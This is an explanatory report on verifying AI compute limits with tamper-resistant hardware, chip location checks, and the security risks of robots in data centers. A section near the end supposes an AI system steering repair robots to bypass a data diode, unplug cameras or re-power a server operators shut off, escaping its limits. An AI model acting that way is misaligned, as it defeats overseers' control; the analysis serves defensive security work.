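A cloud customer has a similar problem with the operator. Attestation was supposed to solve it, but TEE.fail showed that the statements it relies on can be forged. The think tank IFP compares the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when sellers knew far more than buyers and had no good way to prove their claims.

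The hardest case is a state that has promised to limit its AI training, perhaps by capping the computation used for any one model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that major states will not restrain themselves without credible assurance that their rivals are doing the same. But inspections thorough enough to provide that assurance could expose the secrets each state most wants to keep.

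### A second processor in the box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposed way to check such promises without revealing those secrets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes sealing a small extra computer, the guarantee processor, inside a secure enclosure with the accelerator. The guarantee processor would check the accelerator's work against agreed rules and sign a statement of the result. The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from disconnecting the guarantee processor or feeding it false data. The design would be public, so that both sides could look for backdoors and compare randomly chosen chips with the published plans.

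Suppose a state has promised to use no more than 10^26 operations to train any model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its accelerator performs. The processors exchange these counts over encrypted links, add them up, and sign a statement that the total is within the limit. The model and the exact total stay secret.

The count is useful only if the accelerator's record of its work is accurate. Petrie and Aarne would therefore have the guarantee processor read parts of the accelerator's memory and repeat a random sample of the calculations. They suggest making it powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 main computing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it repeats one calculation in 192, the chance that it misses all of m false entries is

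(191/192)^m

An owner who falsifies 10 entries has a 95% chance of escaping detection, but one who falsifies 1,000 has only about a 0.5% chance. Large-scale cheating would therefore be hard to hide, provided the guarantee processor reads the real memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner may be able to fake the data if it passes through other components before reaching the processor.

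Their remedy is an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions can reach the accelerator. They think the network card is the best place for it, because a third party can replace the card without redesigning the accelerator. The interlock would also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. They estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between H100s would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting traffic to the wider network about 0.5%.

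A flexHEG device could also enforce rules. For example, it might stop working unless it received a new license every three months, and the license could require the latest version of the rules. The owner could deliver the license by hand or through a one-way link, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

Building all this into new accelerators would give the best security. But Petrie and Aarne estimated that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the time a manufacturer started work, to replace older ones in frontier AI development. Adding parts to existing machines would be faster, and running the checks as software inside today's TEEs would be faster still. In April 2025 they judged the software version probably insecure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access. The memory-bus attacks that autumn supported their judgment.

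### Breaking the seal, breaking the chip

A tamper-evident enclosure is enough if inspectors can visit and nobody needs to stop a violation immediately. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's accelerators unnoticed.

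If the owner makes a promise about the future, the chip needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, because the owner may later stop admitting inspectors. When the enclosure detects tampering, it has to disable the accelerator as well as erase its keys, the usual response, known as zeroization. A bank's security module is of little use to a thief once its keys are gone, but an accelerator without keys can still train models. If opening the enclosure only erased the keys, the owner might be left with a working chip with no restrictions, which could be what they wanted.

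| Proposed method | What happens when sensors detect tampering | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitors | Stored charge sends a destructive voltage through the chip | The owner may try to disconnect them first |
| Antifuses | Many tiny one-time switches close for good, so the chip cannot run | The chipmaker must design them in from the start |
| Nanothermite | A small pulse ignites a reactive layer that burns the chip | Experimental |
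| Erasing startup code | The chip cannot boot | An owner with a copy of the code may restore it |

The sensors need a battery because the owner can cut off external power. An alternative is to build a mesh into the wall of the enclosure and have the chip derive its key from the mesh's electrical properties, which makes the wall a physical unclonable function (PUF). Cutting the mesh changes the key, even without a battery. But deriving the key can take seconds, while active sensors respond in milliseconds. Losing the key also stops the chip only if the chip needs something that the key decrypts, such as its firmware. A single employee of the manufacturer could leak that firmware, and the leaked copy might work on every chip.

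Buyers have reason to worry about a chip that can destroy itself, because a foreign government might trigger the self-destruction. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely. Buyers would still have to check that the manufacturer had built the chip that way.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

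Makers of security modules have decades of experience with enclosures, but their products give off far less heat than an AI accelerator. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small room heater, and a rack of 72 would produce about 86 kilowatts. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the wall goes around both, it needs openings for air or liquid, and an attacker could insert a probe through an air hole. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam with no straight path to the chip, and using radio waves to detect changes in the foam's shape. A liquid-cooled version could keep its coolant in a closed loop and pass only the heat through the wall.

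Repairs are another obstacle. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and it attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Not all of these problems would require opening an enclosure, but each one that did would give the owner's engineers a legitimate reason to get inside. Including spare accelerators and never opening the enclosure would be safer.

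Suppose 5% of accelerators fail each year, independently of one another. In an enclosure with 72 accelerators, the chance of at least one failure in the first year is 1 − 0.95^72, or about 98%. With eight spares, for 80 accelerators in total, the enclosure would have about a 98% chance of still having 72 working after a year. Over four years, though, about 15 of the 80 would fail, so the owner would need more spares or would have to accept having fewer working accelerators over time.

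False alarms cost more here than in a bank because they destroy expensive hardware as well as keys. If each enclosure had one false alarm per century, an owner of 10,000 separately enclosed accelerators would lose about $3 million worth of them a year. If each enclosure held 72 accelerators and had the same alarm rate, alarms would be rarer but each would destroy a whole rack, so the average loss would be the same.

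Large enclosures are easier to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But they have more surface to defend, and an attacker who gets through one reaches many accelerators at once. Petrie and Aarne give the extreme example of an enclosure that is an entire data center. Its walls and cameras would serve the same purpose as the mesh in a bank's module, but only if the cameras reported to someone other than the owner. Repairs and cooling would be much easier, but every technician in the building would be an insider working for the adversary. A building-sized enclosure also suits tamper evidence better than tamper response, since few owners would accept a system that could destroy every chip in the building by mistake.

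### Covert and overt adversaries

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between covert adversaries, who break the rules only if they expect to avoid detection, and overt adversaries, who are willing to break them openly. A company evading its own country's laws is normally covert. It has to involve few people, because any of them might talk, although dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in cheating on emissions tests. A state that secretly violates a treaty is also covert, but it could assign hundreds of experts to the job.

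Random inspections work well against large-scale covert tampering. If an owner has tampered with 100 of 10,000 accelerators, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognize tampering whenever they see it. If the owner has tampered with only one, the chance falls to 3%. The owner could also report that accelerator as lost.

Inspections deter a covert adversary because it wants to avoid the consequences of discovery. A state that announces it is leaving a treaty has already accepted those consequences. It can turn inspectors away and cut every seal, and other countries would learn nothing new from the broken seals. At that point, only a tamper-responsive enclosure can still protect the agreement.

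Smugglers change from one kind of adversary to the other when the chips arrive. They have to hide the chips from customs officers and the manufacturer on the way, but nobody will inspect the chips in a country that welcomes them.

An overt adversary may still keep the agreement if it would gain little by breaking it. Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theory model to suggest when an AI treaty would be stable. The parties would have to detect a violation early enough that the violator had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race. They would also have to see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and not regard winning as much better than the existing balance of power. These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why the time it takes to unlock a fleet of chips matters.

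### Would 10,000 chips take too long?

An attacker can steal a secret from one chip, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. Some argue that if removing the restrictions from each chip takes weeks of laboratory work, the attack is useless for training. The table tests this argument for 10,000 chips, assuming each laboratory bench handles one chip at a time and runs day and night.

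| Time per chip | Total time on one bench | Benches needed to finish in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | About 380 years | 770 |
| 7 hours | About 8 years | About 16 |
| 10 minutes | About 10 weeks | 1 |

At two weeks per chip, even 100 benches would take almost four years to unlock 10,000 chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a generation of accelerators remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one comes out. If a newer generation was already on sale when the work began, the last chips could be out of date by the time the attackers unlocked them. If the work also ruined one chip in five, the attackers would need 12,500 chips to end up with 10,000.

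This would stop a smuggler, but a determined state could build more benches. If each of 770 benches needed one €200,000 machine, the equipment would cost €154 million, less than the $300 million price of 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. Finding hundreds of skilled operators might be harder than finding the money. The state might also need fewer chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators, and 158 benches could unlock that many in 26 weeks if each chip took two weeks.

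The argument also assumes that the attack stays slow. Christopher Tarnovsky took six months to work out how to attack Infineon's security chip but only six or seven hours to repeat the attack. At seven hours per chip, the state would need about 16 benches. The attackers could also use the first few chips to look for a software flaw that would let them unlock the rest without opening more enclosures.

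A stolen key could have the same effect. If all the chips shared one secret, as pay-TV cards often did, extracting it from one chip would be enough. Giving each chip its own key prevents this, but an attacker who stole the key used to sign the chips' licenses could still issue valid licenses for the whole fleet. Requiring signatures from several states would make that harder. Even with separate keys, one compromised device could read or forge some of the traffic in its cluster, because Petrie and Aarne's network design gives each device keys belonging to the devices it communicates with.

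The argument from scale therefore holds only when the attacker must repeat slow physical work on every chip. Scale does not protect model weights, because one compromised accelerator may be enough to steal them.

Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat today's best secure enclosures. The argument from scale depends on the cost of defeating each additional device, which they say is difficult to estimate. In their view, a flexHEG system is good enough if breaking it costs most actors more than they would gain. They offer the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for imperfect verification that still made cheating costlier. That precedent isn't encouraging, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after signing.

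The prototypes they described in April 2025 covered only parts of the design. One monitored an accelerator through detailed measurements of its power consumption. Another used radio waves to detect intrusion into an enclosure, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a complete working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. IFP has proposed a three-year public program of about $30 million to build a prototype and test it in realistic conditions.

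### Checking where a chip is

Governments and chipmakers have moved faster on a simpler question, whether an exported chip is still where it should be. CSET considers a "ping-based" system the most practical option, backed by physical inspections. In such a system, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the answer takes time t, the chip can be no farther away than

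d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. An answer that reaches a server in Singapore after 4 milliseconds must come from within 600 kilometers. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers away, so an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but they can't make it seem closer.

The owner can defeat this check by extracting the chip's signing key. A cheap computer in Singapore could then answer for an accelerator in Shanghai. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to extract each one, so the argument from scale applies here too. A smuggler could more simply disconnect the chip and never answer. Petrie and colleagues describe a stricter version in which a chip stops working if it can't prove that it is near a trusted server, but that would again require hardware that resists tampering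 by its owner.

CSET concludes that a system that only reports missing chips would give investigators useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. It also warns that such systems have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

The proposed US Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced AI chips and make chipmakers report possible diversion, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill. An August 2025 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required a location mechanism on covered chips before export, starting within a year. A June 2026 amendment by Huizenga (2026) instead begins with a government assessment of the available mechanisms. In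 July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) said the Senate's annual defense bill would include the act, but senators were still considering it in mid-November.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the requirement is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that "of course" they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

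On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of GPUs. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and Nvidia also checks customers' sites after delivery. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free, so cost is no reason to refuse it, but a smuggler's customers have no contract with Nvidia that requires them to use it. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone.

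Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. A company in China can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, and the check would correctly place them in Malaysia. The US Commerce Department has issued separate rules on remote access, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide.

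## How do robots change what hardware protection must do?

Apart from the drone strikes, every physical attack so far needed a person to handle the hardware. Four-legged robots now patrol some data centers, and Meta is testing robots that unplug cables and restart servers. A robot with hands has the same physical access as a technician, but an attacker may be able to take control of it from another country.

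### Robot patrols

Boston Dynamics and Ghost Robotics sell four-legged robots that patrol data centers with cameras, watching for intruders and for faults such as leaks. Boston Dynamics' Spot costs $175,000 to $300,000 (Angelo, 2026, *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece*), and Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 starts at $165,000 (Entrepreneur, *Data Centers Are Deploying $175,000 Robot Dogs*). One customer, Novva, uses Spot on a 100-acre campus in Utah (Utah Business, *This robot dog can patrol your data center*).

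Ghost Robotics says a human guard costs about $150,000 a year and suggests employing one guard and a robot instead of two guards, according to eWeek's *Meet the $300K Robot Dogs Guarding Massive Data Centers* (2026). If a guard costs that much, a $300,000 robot pays for itself in two years, which fits Boston Dynamics' estimate. But private guards in the US earn about $40,000 a year on average, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. At $40,000 a year, the robot would take seven and a half years to pay for itself. That time could be shorter because employers pay more than the wage and a data center may want better-trained guards, but someone would still have to watch the robot's video.

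In Sandia's terms, these robots help with detection, while people respond. ASIS International's *Lessons Learned from Letting the DroneDogs Out* describes a version of Spot run by Asylon, whose staff watch the video from a center near Philadelphia and alert guards at the site. In December 2023, one of these robots walked around a container at a California utility yard and found a woman with bolt cutters who had cut through the fence. She threw rocks at the robot, tried to push it over and tried to take some spools of copper cable. By then the operator had alerted the guards, and she fled without the cable. This account comes from Asylon, and a trained team would be much harder to stop than one angry trespasser.

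Other customers have been less satisfied. An investigation by Proof News, published with 404 Media, found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. San Antonio's airport tried a robot for a month in 2024 and decided not to lease it, partly because it did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. Several of the failed trials took place in parks, stations and garages, where most strangers have a right to be, so intruders are harder to spot there than in a fenced data center.

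### Meta's robot technicians

Unlike patrol robots, which stay away from the chips, Meta's new robots touch the servers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) describes the trials using WIRED's interviews with current and former workers. Two double-armed robots from Watney Robotics have practiced cabling work in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Meta is also testing a Kinova arm to switch servers off and on. In New Albany, Ohio, it is testing ABB machines to reseat parts, or pull them out and push them back in to restore the connection.

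The robots still work under supervision and more slowly than people. Meta's inventory robots, an older project, can have trouble with corners and cables, and their grayscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Some robots need a person to move them between buildings. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not equipped for the intensive cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, the kind of machine an AI data center most needs to maintain. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had produced many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

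One Meta worker guessed that a working cable robot could remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles, but the robot does not work well yet. Meta's spokesperson said the company needs "more workers, not fewer", according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*.

Other research suggests that the cabling problem will get easier. Microsoft reports an experiment in which one robot arm moved tangled cables aside and another plugged a network transceiver into the port behind them. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* describes a much larger goal of robots that handle hardware from rack assembly to disposal. Foxconn has trained humanoid robots to insert cables and may use them to build GB300 servers in Houston, according to Techzine's *Nvidia and Foxconn are testing humanoid robots in an AI server factory*. A factory is easier for a robot than a data hall because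 the robot handles the same kind of server in the same position all day.

### Hijacked robots

An attacker who wants a technician's help has to bribe, threaten or deceive a human, or exploit a software flaw in a robot. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a 2025 RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, calls the robot case a "robotics insider threat".

Researchers have found such flaws in robots already on sale, including one that guards data centers. In October 2025 Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*. The Vision 60 and the tablet that steers it exchanged commands without encrypting them or checking who had sent them, so an attacker could imitate the tablet and take full control. The robot's internal network also accepted any device plugged into its sockets. A second INCIBE advisory, published in July 2026, described how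 anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch through its cameras and steer it without a login. Neither advisory reported a fix.

A patrol robot has no hands to tamper with hardware, but an attacker who hijacks it could use it to see where the guards are, or move it away from the part of the fence they plan to cut.

Humanoid robots do have hands, and in August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme showed how to take over one Chinese model, the Unitree G1, from Bluetooth range without a password. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) explains that the robot accepted setup messages from anyone nearby, and that Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in user without checking ownership. A hacked G1 could then infect another in range, though Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid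 Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes a second way to gain full control. Unitree fixed its cloud service in July and released firmware in September that reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack.

A robot can also leak information without being hacked. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1 sent sensor data to two outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. In a data hall, that data could include pictures of open racks. The researchers still considered the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Part of its encryption was deterministic, like the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited.

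The arms that technicians' robots are likely to use have had similar problems. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* reports a 2026 flaw in the operating system of Universal Robots' arms that let attackers run commands without logging in. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Microsoft's cable experiment used two Universal Robots arms.

On December 2, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON launched a database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that of the 1,134 flaws assessed, attackers could exploit 897 over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. That number may be low because researchers look for network flaws more often, since they can do so without taking a robot apart. Only about half of the 255 flaws specific to robots had a confirmed fix.

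In all these demonstrations, researchers attacked robots outside data centers, and none used a robot to open a server. It is therefore an inference that a hijacked robot could be used to compromise a chip. The inference is small for sabotage, because the jobs in Meta's trials already include cutting power and pulling out parts. Planting an interposer on the memory bus would be harder, because someone would first have to get the device to the robot, perhaps in a box of spare memory modules. But the TEE.fail attack needed control of both the server's operating system and its memory slot, and a remote hacker who controlled the server and the robot that repairs it would have both.

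Under Sandia's delay rule, a hijacked technician robot leaves the guards very little time to respond. It is already past the fence, the wall and the hall door, so the only delay left is the time the robot needs to carry out the attack. It may not set off an alarm, because technician robots normally work at the racks.

Having two robots of the same model check each other would not help much, because one software flaw can affect every robot in the building. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding such a flaw in a given year, the chance that both robots are compromised is also 1%.

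### Places and risks that people avoid

A burglar risks injury and arrest, and if caught may name whoever hired them, while someone who sends a robot mostly risks losing the robot. Vermeer and colleagues expect criminals to use hijacked robots to reduce their own risk of injury or identification.

So far, the evidence that robots can go where people shouldn't comes from robots that defenders use. ASIS International describes how Asylon fitted its robot with chemical sensors so that it could enter a contaminated area before emergency crews. Spot can climb stairs, carry about 31 pounds and work at temperatures from −20 to 55 °C. Burglary by robot is still a forecast, and a robot that struggled with corners and cables, as Meta's did, would be bad at it.

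Sandia's calculations leave out deterrence, so an intruder's lack of fear does not change the chance of stopping any single attempt, but it may change the number of attempts. If guards stop 99% of intrusions, a human team that tries once has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who could afford to lose 100 robots, sent one at a time, would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the owner learned nothing from the earlier attempts. Any competent owner would improve the defenses long before the hundredth robot, but stopping 99% of intrusions is less reassuring when the attacker can afford to lose many robots.

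A small robot could also get in through a duct or cable opening too small for a person, avoiding the delay at the doors. The SL5 draft's rule that pipes and ducts must not create a way through the wall would help, as long as builders apply it to openings that small. Sensors would also need to detect objects smaller and cooler than a person without raising false alarms for rats.

### Skilled laboratory work

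Guards cannot protect a chip once it is in an attacker's laboratory. One limit on the attacker there is the shortage of skilled reverse engineers.

Software already does some of the analysis in physical attacks on chips, such as joining microscope images and finding key bits in laser images. But people still did the delicate handling, and Courbon and colleagues spent half a day preparing each chip.

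Robots are forecast to take over this preparation too. Meta's trials are only a rough guide, because a laboratory is in some ways an easier place for a robot to work than a data hall. The sample sits in a known position with nothing tangled around it, and a mistake destroys one chip rather than a running server.

Automation could reduce the number of trained operators an attacker needs. In the earlier example, a state needs 770 benches to unlock 10,000 chips in 26 weeks. Keeping one operator at each bench at all times would take more than 3,200 trained operators, each working 40 hours a week. If one operator could supervise ten automated benches, the state would need about 320. That would remove the shortage of people, but the attack would still be expensive because the state would have to buy the 770 machines.

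Automation helps most with repeating an attack, but Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip was already quick to repeat. Devising it was the slow part, and AI could speed that up by finding flaws in a chip's design. On December 2, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The designers have since patched it. Claude was reading the published design, which is much easier than working one out from a finished chip. Still, an attacker who finds a flaw this way may not need a microscope, though designers can remove the flaw before manufacture if they find it first.

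### AI systems that can reach their own hardware

An AI model runs on accelerators that need maintenance. If the model also schedules the repairs and directs the robots that do them, it can affect the machines it runs on, including the parts meant to limit it.

RAND's data center design includes a data diode, a one-way link that can stop any program, however capable, from sending model weights out of a secure zone. A robot could bypass the diode by plugging in an ordinary cable beside it, and swapping network cables is one of the jobs Meta is trying to automate. A robot could also disconnect a camera or restore power to a server that an operator had switched off.

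The flexHEG proposals assume that the owner may attack the chip with plenty of time and spare parts. An AI system controlling the robots in a data hall would be in much the same position. A tamper-responsive enclosure would work against it as it does against the owner, and Tegmark and Omohundro's provably compliant hardware is meant for this kind of attacker. But the chipmakers' decision to leave physical attacks out of scope would be harder to defend, because software running on the machine could now carry them out.

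This would matter even if the AI had no goals of its own, because a hacker who took over its account, or slipped instructions into the text it reads, would gain the same access.

The evidence here is the weakest of the four. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI agent on a G1 robot and had it gather information, then prepare an attack on the manufacturer's cloud servers. This shows that a robot can carry an AI hacker into a building's network. However, the researchers chose the task, and the target was another computer, not the hardware the agent ran on. Meta's robots work under human supervision. With the robots of 2026, an AI system trying to evade its limits would probably find a software flaw faster than a robot could rewire a rack.

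### How robots could help the defender

Robots could also reduce the number of people with access. In the earlier bribery example, if 20 people can enter the hall instead of 100, the chance that at least one would accept a bribe falls from about 10% to about 2%. But the owner would also have to count the people who write and update the robots' software, some of whom work for another company. A dishonest programmer there could reach every hall that uses the robot.

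A robot can record every movement it makes and film its work. An inspector could replay this record slowly and compare it with thousands of ordinary repairs, which a guard watching a technician cannot do. This works only if the record goes straight to a machine that the robot cannot alter, because someone with full control of the robot could otherwise change the record too.

Robots could also shorten the guards' response. Guards lose time when they send someone to check whether an alarm is real, and a robot already nearby can check while they set out. The invented data center from the delay rule example shows how much this could help and how much the other changes could hurt. Its guards take 9 minutes to arrive. The fence alarm detects 50% of intruders and leaves 10.5 minutes before a human intruder finishes, the wall alarm detects 80% and leaves 10 minutes, and the hall door alarm detects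 90% and leaves 8 minutes.

| Change | Alarms that come early enough | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fence, wall | 90% |
| A patrol robot raises detection at the fence to 80% | Fence, wall | 96% |
| A robot checks alarms, so guards arrive in 7 minutes | Fence, wall, hall door | 99% |
| A small robot intruder avoids the hall door by using a duct | None | 0% |
| A hijacked robot technician starts at the rack | None | 0% |

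In the duct example, the intruder saves the 3 minutes that the hall door would have taken. Even an alarm at the fence then leaves the guards only 7.5 minutes, and they need 9. This calculation uses exact times, so the real chances would be less extreme. The San Antonio trial also gives reason to doubt the 7-minute figure until someone has measured it. Patrol robots can't fight, and Boston Dynamics' license forbids customers to arm its robots, so the guards still have to defeat the intruder when they arrive.

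### RAND on robots and advanced AI

Vermeer and colleagues looked at robots across the whole economy, including cars, drones and household machines. They most fear the combination of many robots and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An attacker with AGI might exploit a flaw shared by millions of robots and direct all of them at once. They warn that robots could be "a software update away" from this.

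They nevertheless think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing good practice for computer-controlled machines could handle the risks if people apply it properly. They worry much more about a robot that combines high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI model. A hacked humanoid could do far more harm than a hacked robot vacuum cleaner because it can do almost anything a person can.

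The paper's argument rests on expert judgment, and much of it depends on the condition that people apply good practice. The Vision 60's missing login supports both the argument and its condition. Checking who sends a command is one of the oldest practices in computer security, so preventing the flaw required no new research, but Ghost Robotics sold the robot without that check.

Vermeer and colleagues would also vary the rules by location. They would allow a simple cleaning robot in most offices, regulate it on a military base, and ban it from a military command center or the Oval Office, where the labor it saves is worth far less than the secrets it could expose. They don't say which rules should apply in an AI data center. By the same reasoning, a hall of ordinary rental servers would need rules closer to those for an office, while a hall that holds a frontier model's weights would need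 rules closer to those for a command center.

### Limiting what a robot can reach

The US government has started by restricting robots based on where they are made. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) stopped granting new models of foreign-made mobile robots the authorization they need to be sold, citing risks including that someone could "remotely commandeer the robots". Models it had already approved can stay on sale, and the defense department can grant exceptions. A defense bill that the House passed the same month would also stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). These measures reduce the risk of a backdoor from a hostile manufacturer, but they don't address careless design by American companies such as Ghost Robotics.

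A data center owner can add protection by limiting what each robot can do. Vermeer and colleagues recommend "least functionality", which means giving a robot only the hardware and software its job requires. A robot that swaps network cables does not need a tool that opens servers. If it runs on a rail that ends before the racks with the most sensitive keys, a hacker can't drive it to those racks.

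Another proposal is to set up keep-out zones, marked by radio transmitters that tell robots to stay away. These would help with a robot that has gone off course, but a hijacked robot might ignore the signal, and a robot built by an attacker would have no receiver. A locked door is a more reliable way to keep robots out of a data hall.

The control network needs similar limits. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots accept wireless signals only from authorized controllers, and software updates only while plugged into an authorized charging station. The first rule would have blocked strangers' commands to both the Vision 60 and the G1, provided the robots checked the sender properly. The owner of a data hall could go further and put its robots on a network with no connection to the office computers or to the servers they repair. The flaw in Universal Robots' software was more dangerous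 on badly separated networks, where an attacker who hacked a workstation could take over the arms nearby.

An emergency stop can make up for the missing delay. Guards need minutes to reach a hijacked robot, but a switch can cut its power in a second or two. If an independent monitor detected 90% of forbidden movements in time, the chance of interruption in the last row of the table would rise from zero to about 90%. The robot's power supply should have a physical switch, because a stop button in the robot's own app might fail during an attack. One of the Vision 60's flaws let an attacker cut off the real operator.

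The same reasoning applies to rack doors. An owner could fit latches that no robot can release, and have a person unlock each rack after checking that it needs a repair. This need not take many people. Meta had about nine interruptions a day while training Llama 3. Even if every one had required opening a rack, one employee per shift could have approved all the openings.

The approval should not travel over the robots' network, because a hacker could forge it there. Using a physical key for the rack door is slower than clicking on a screen, but much harder to fake from another country. The person with the key should also check inside the server before locking the rack again.
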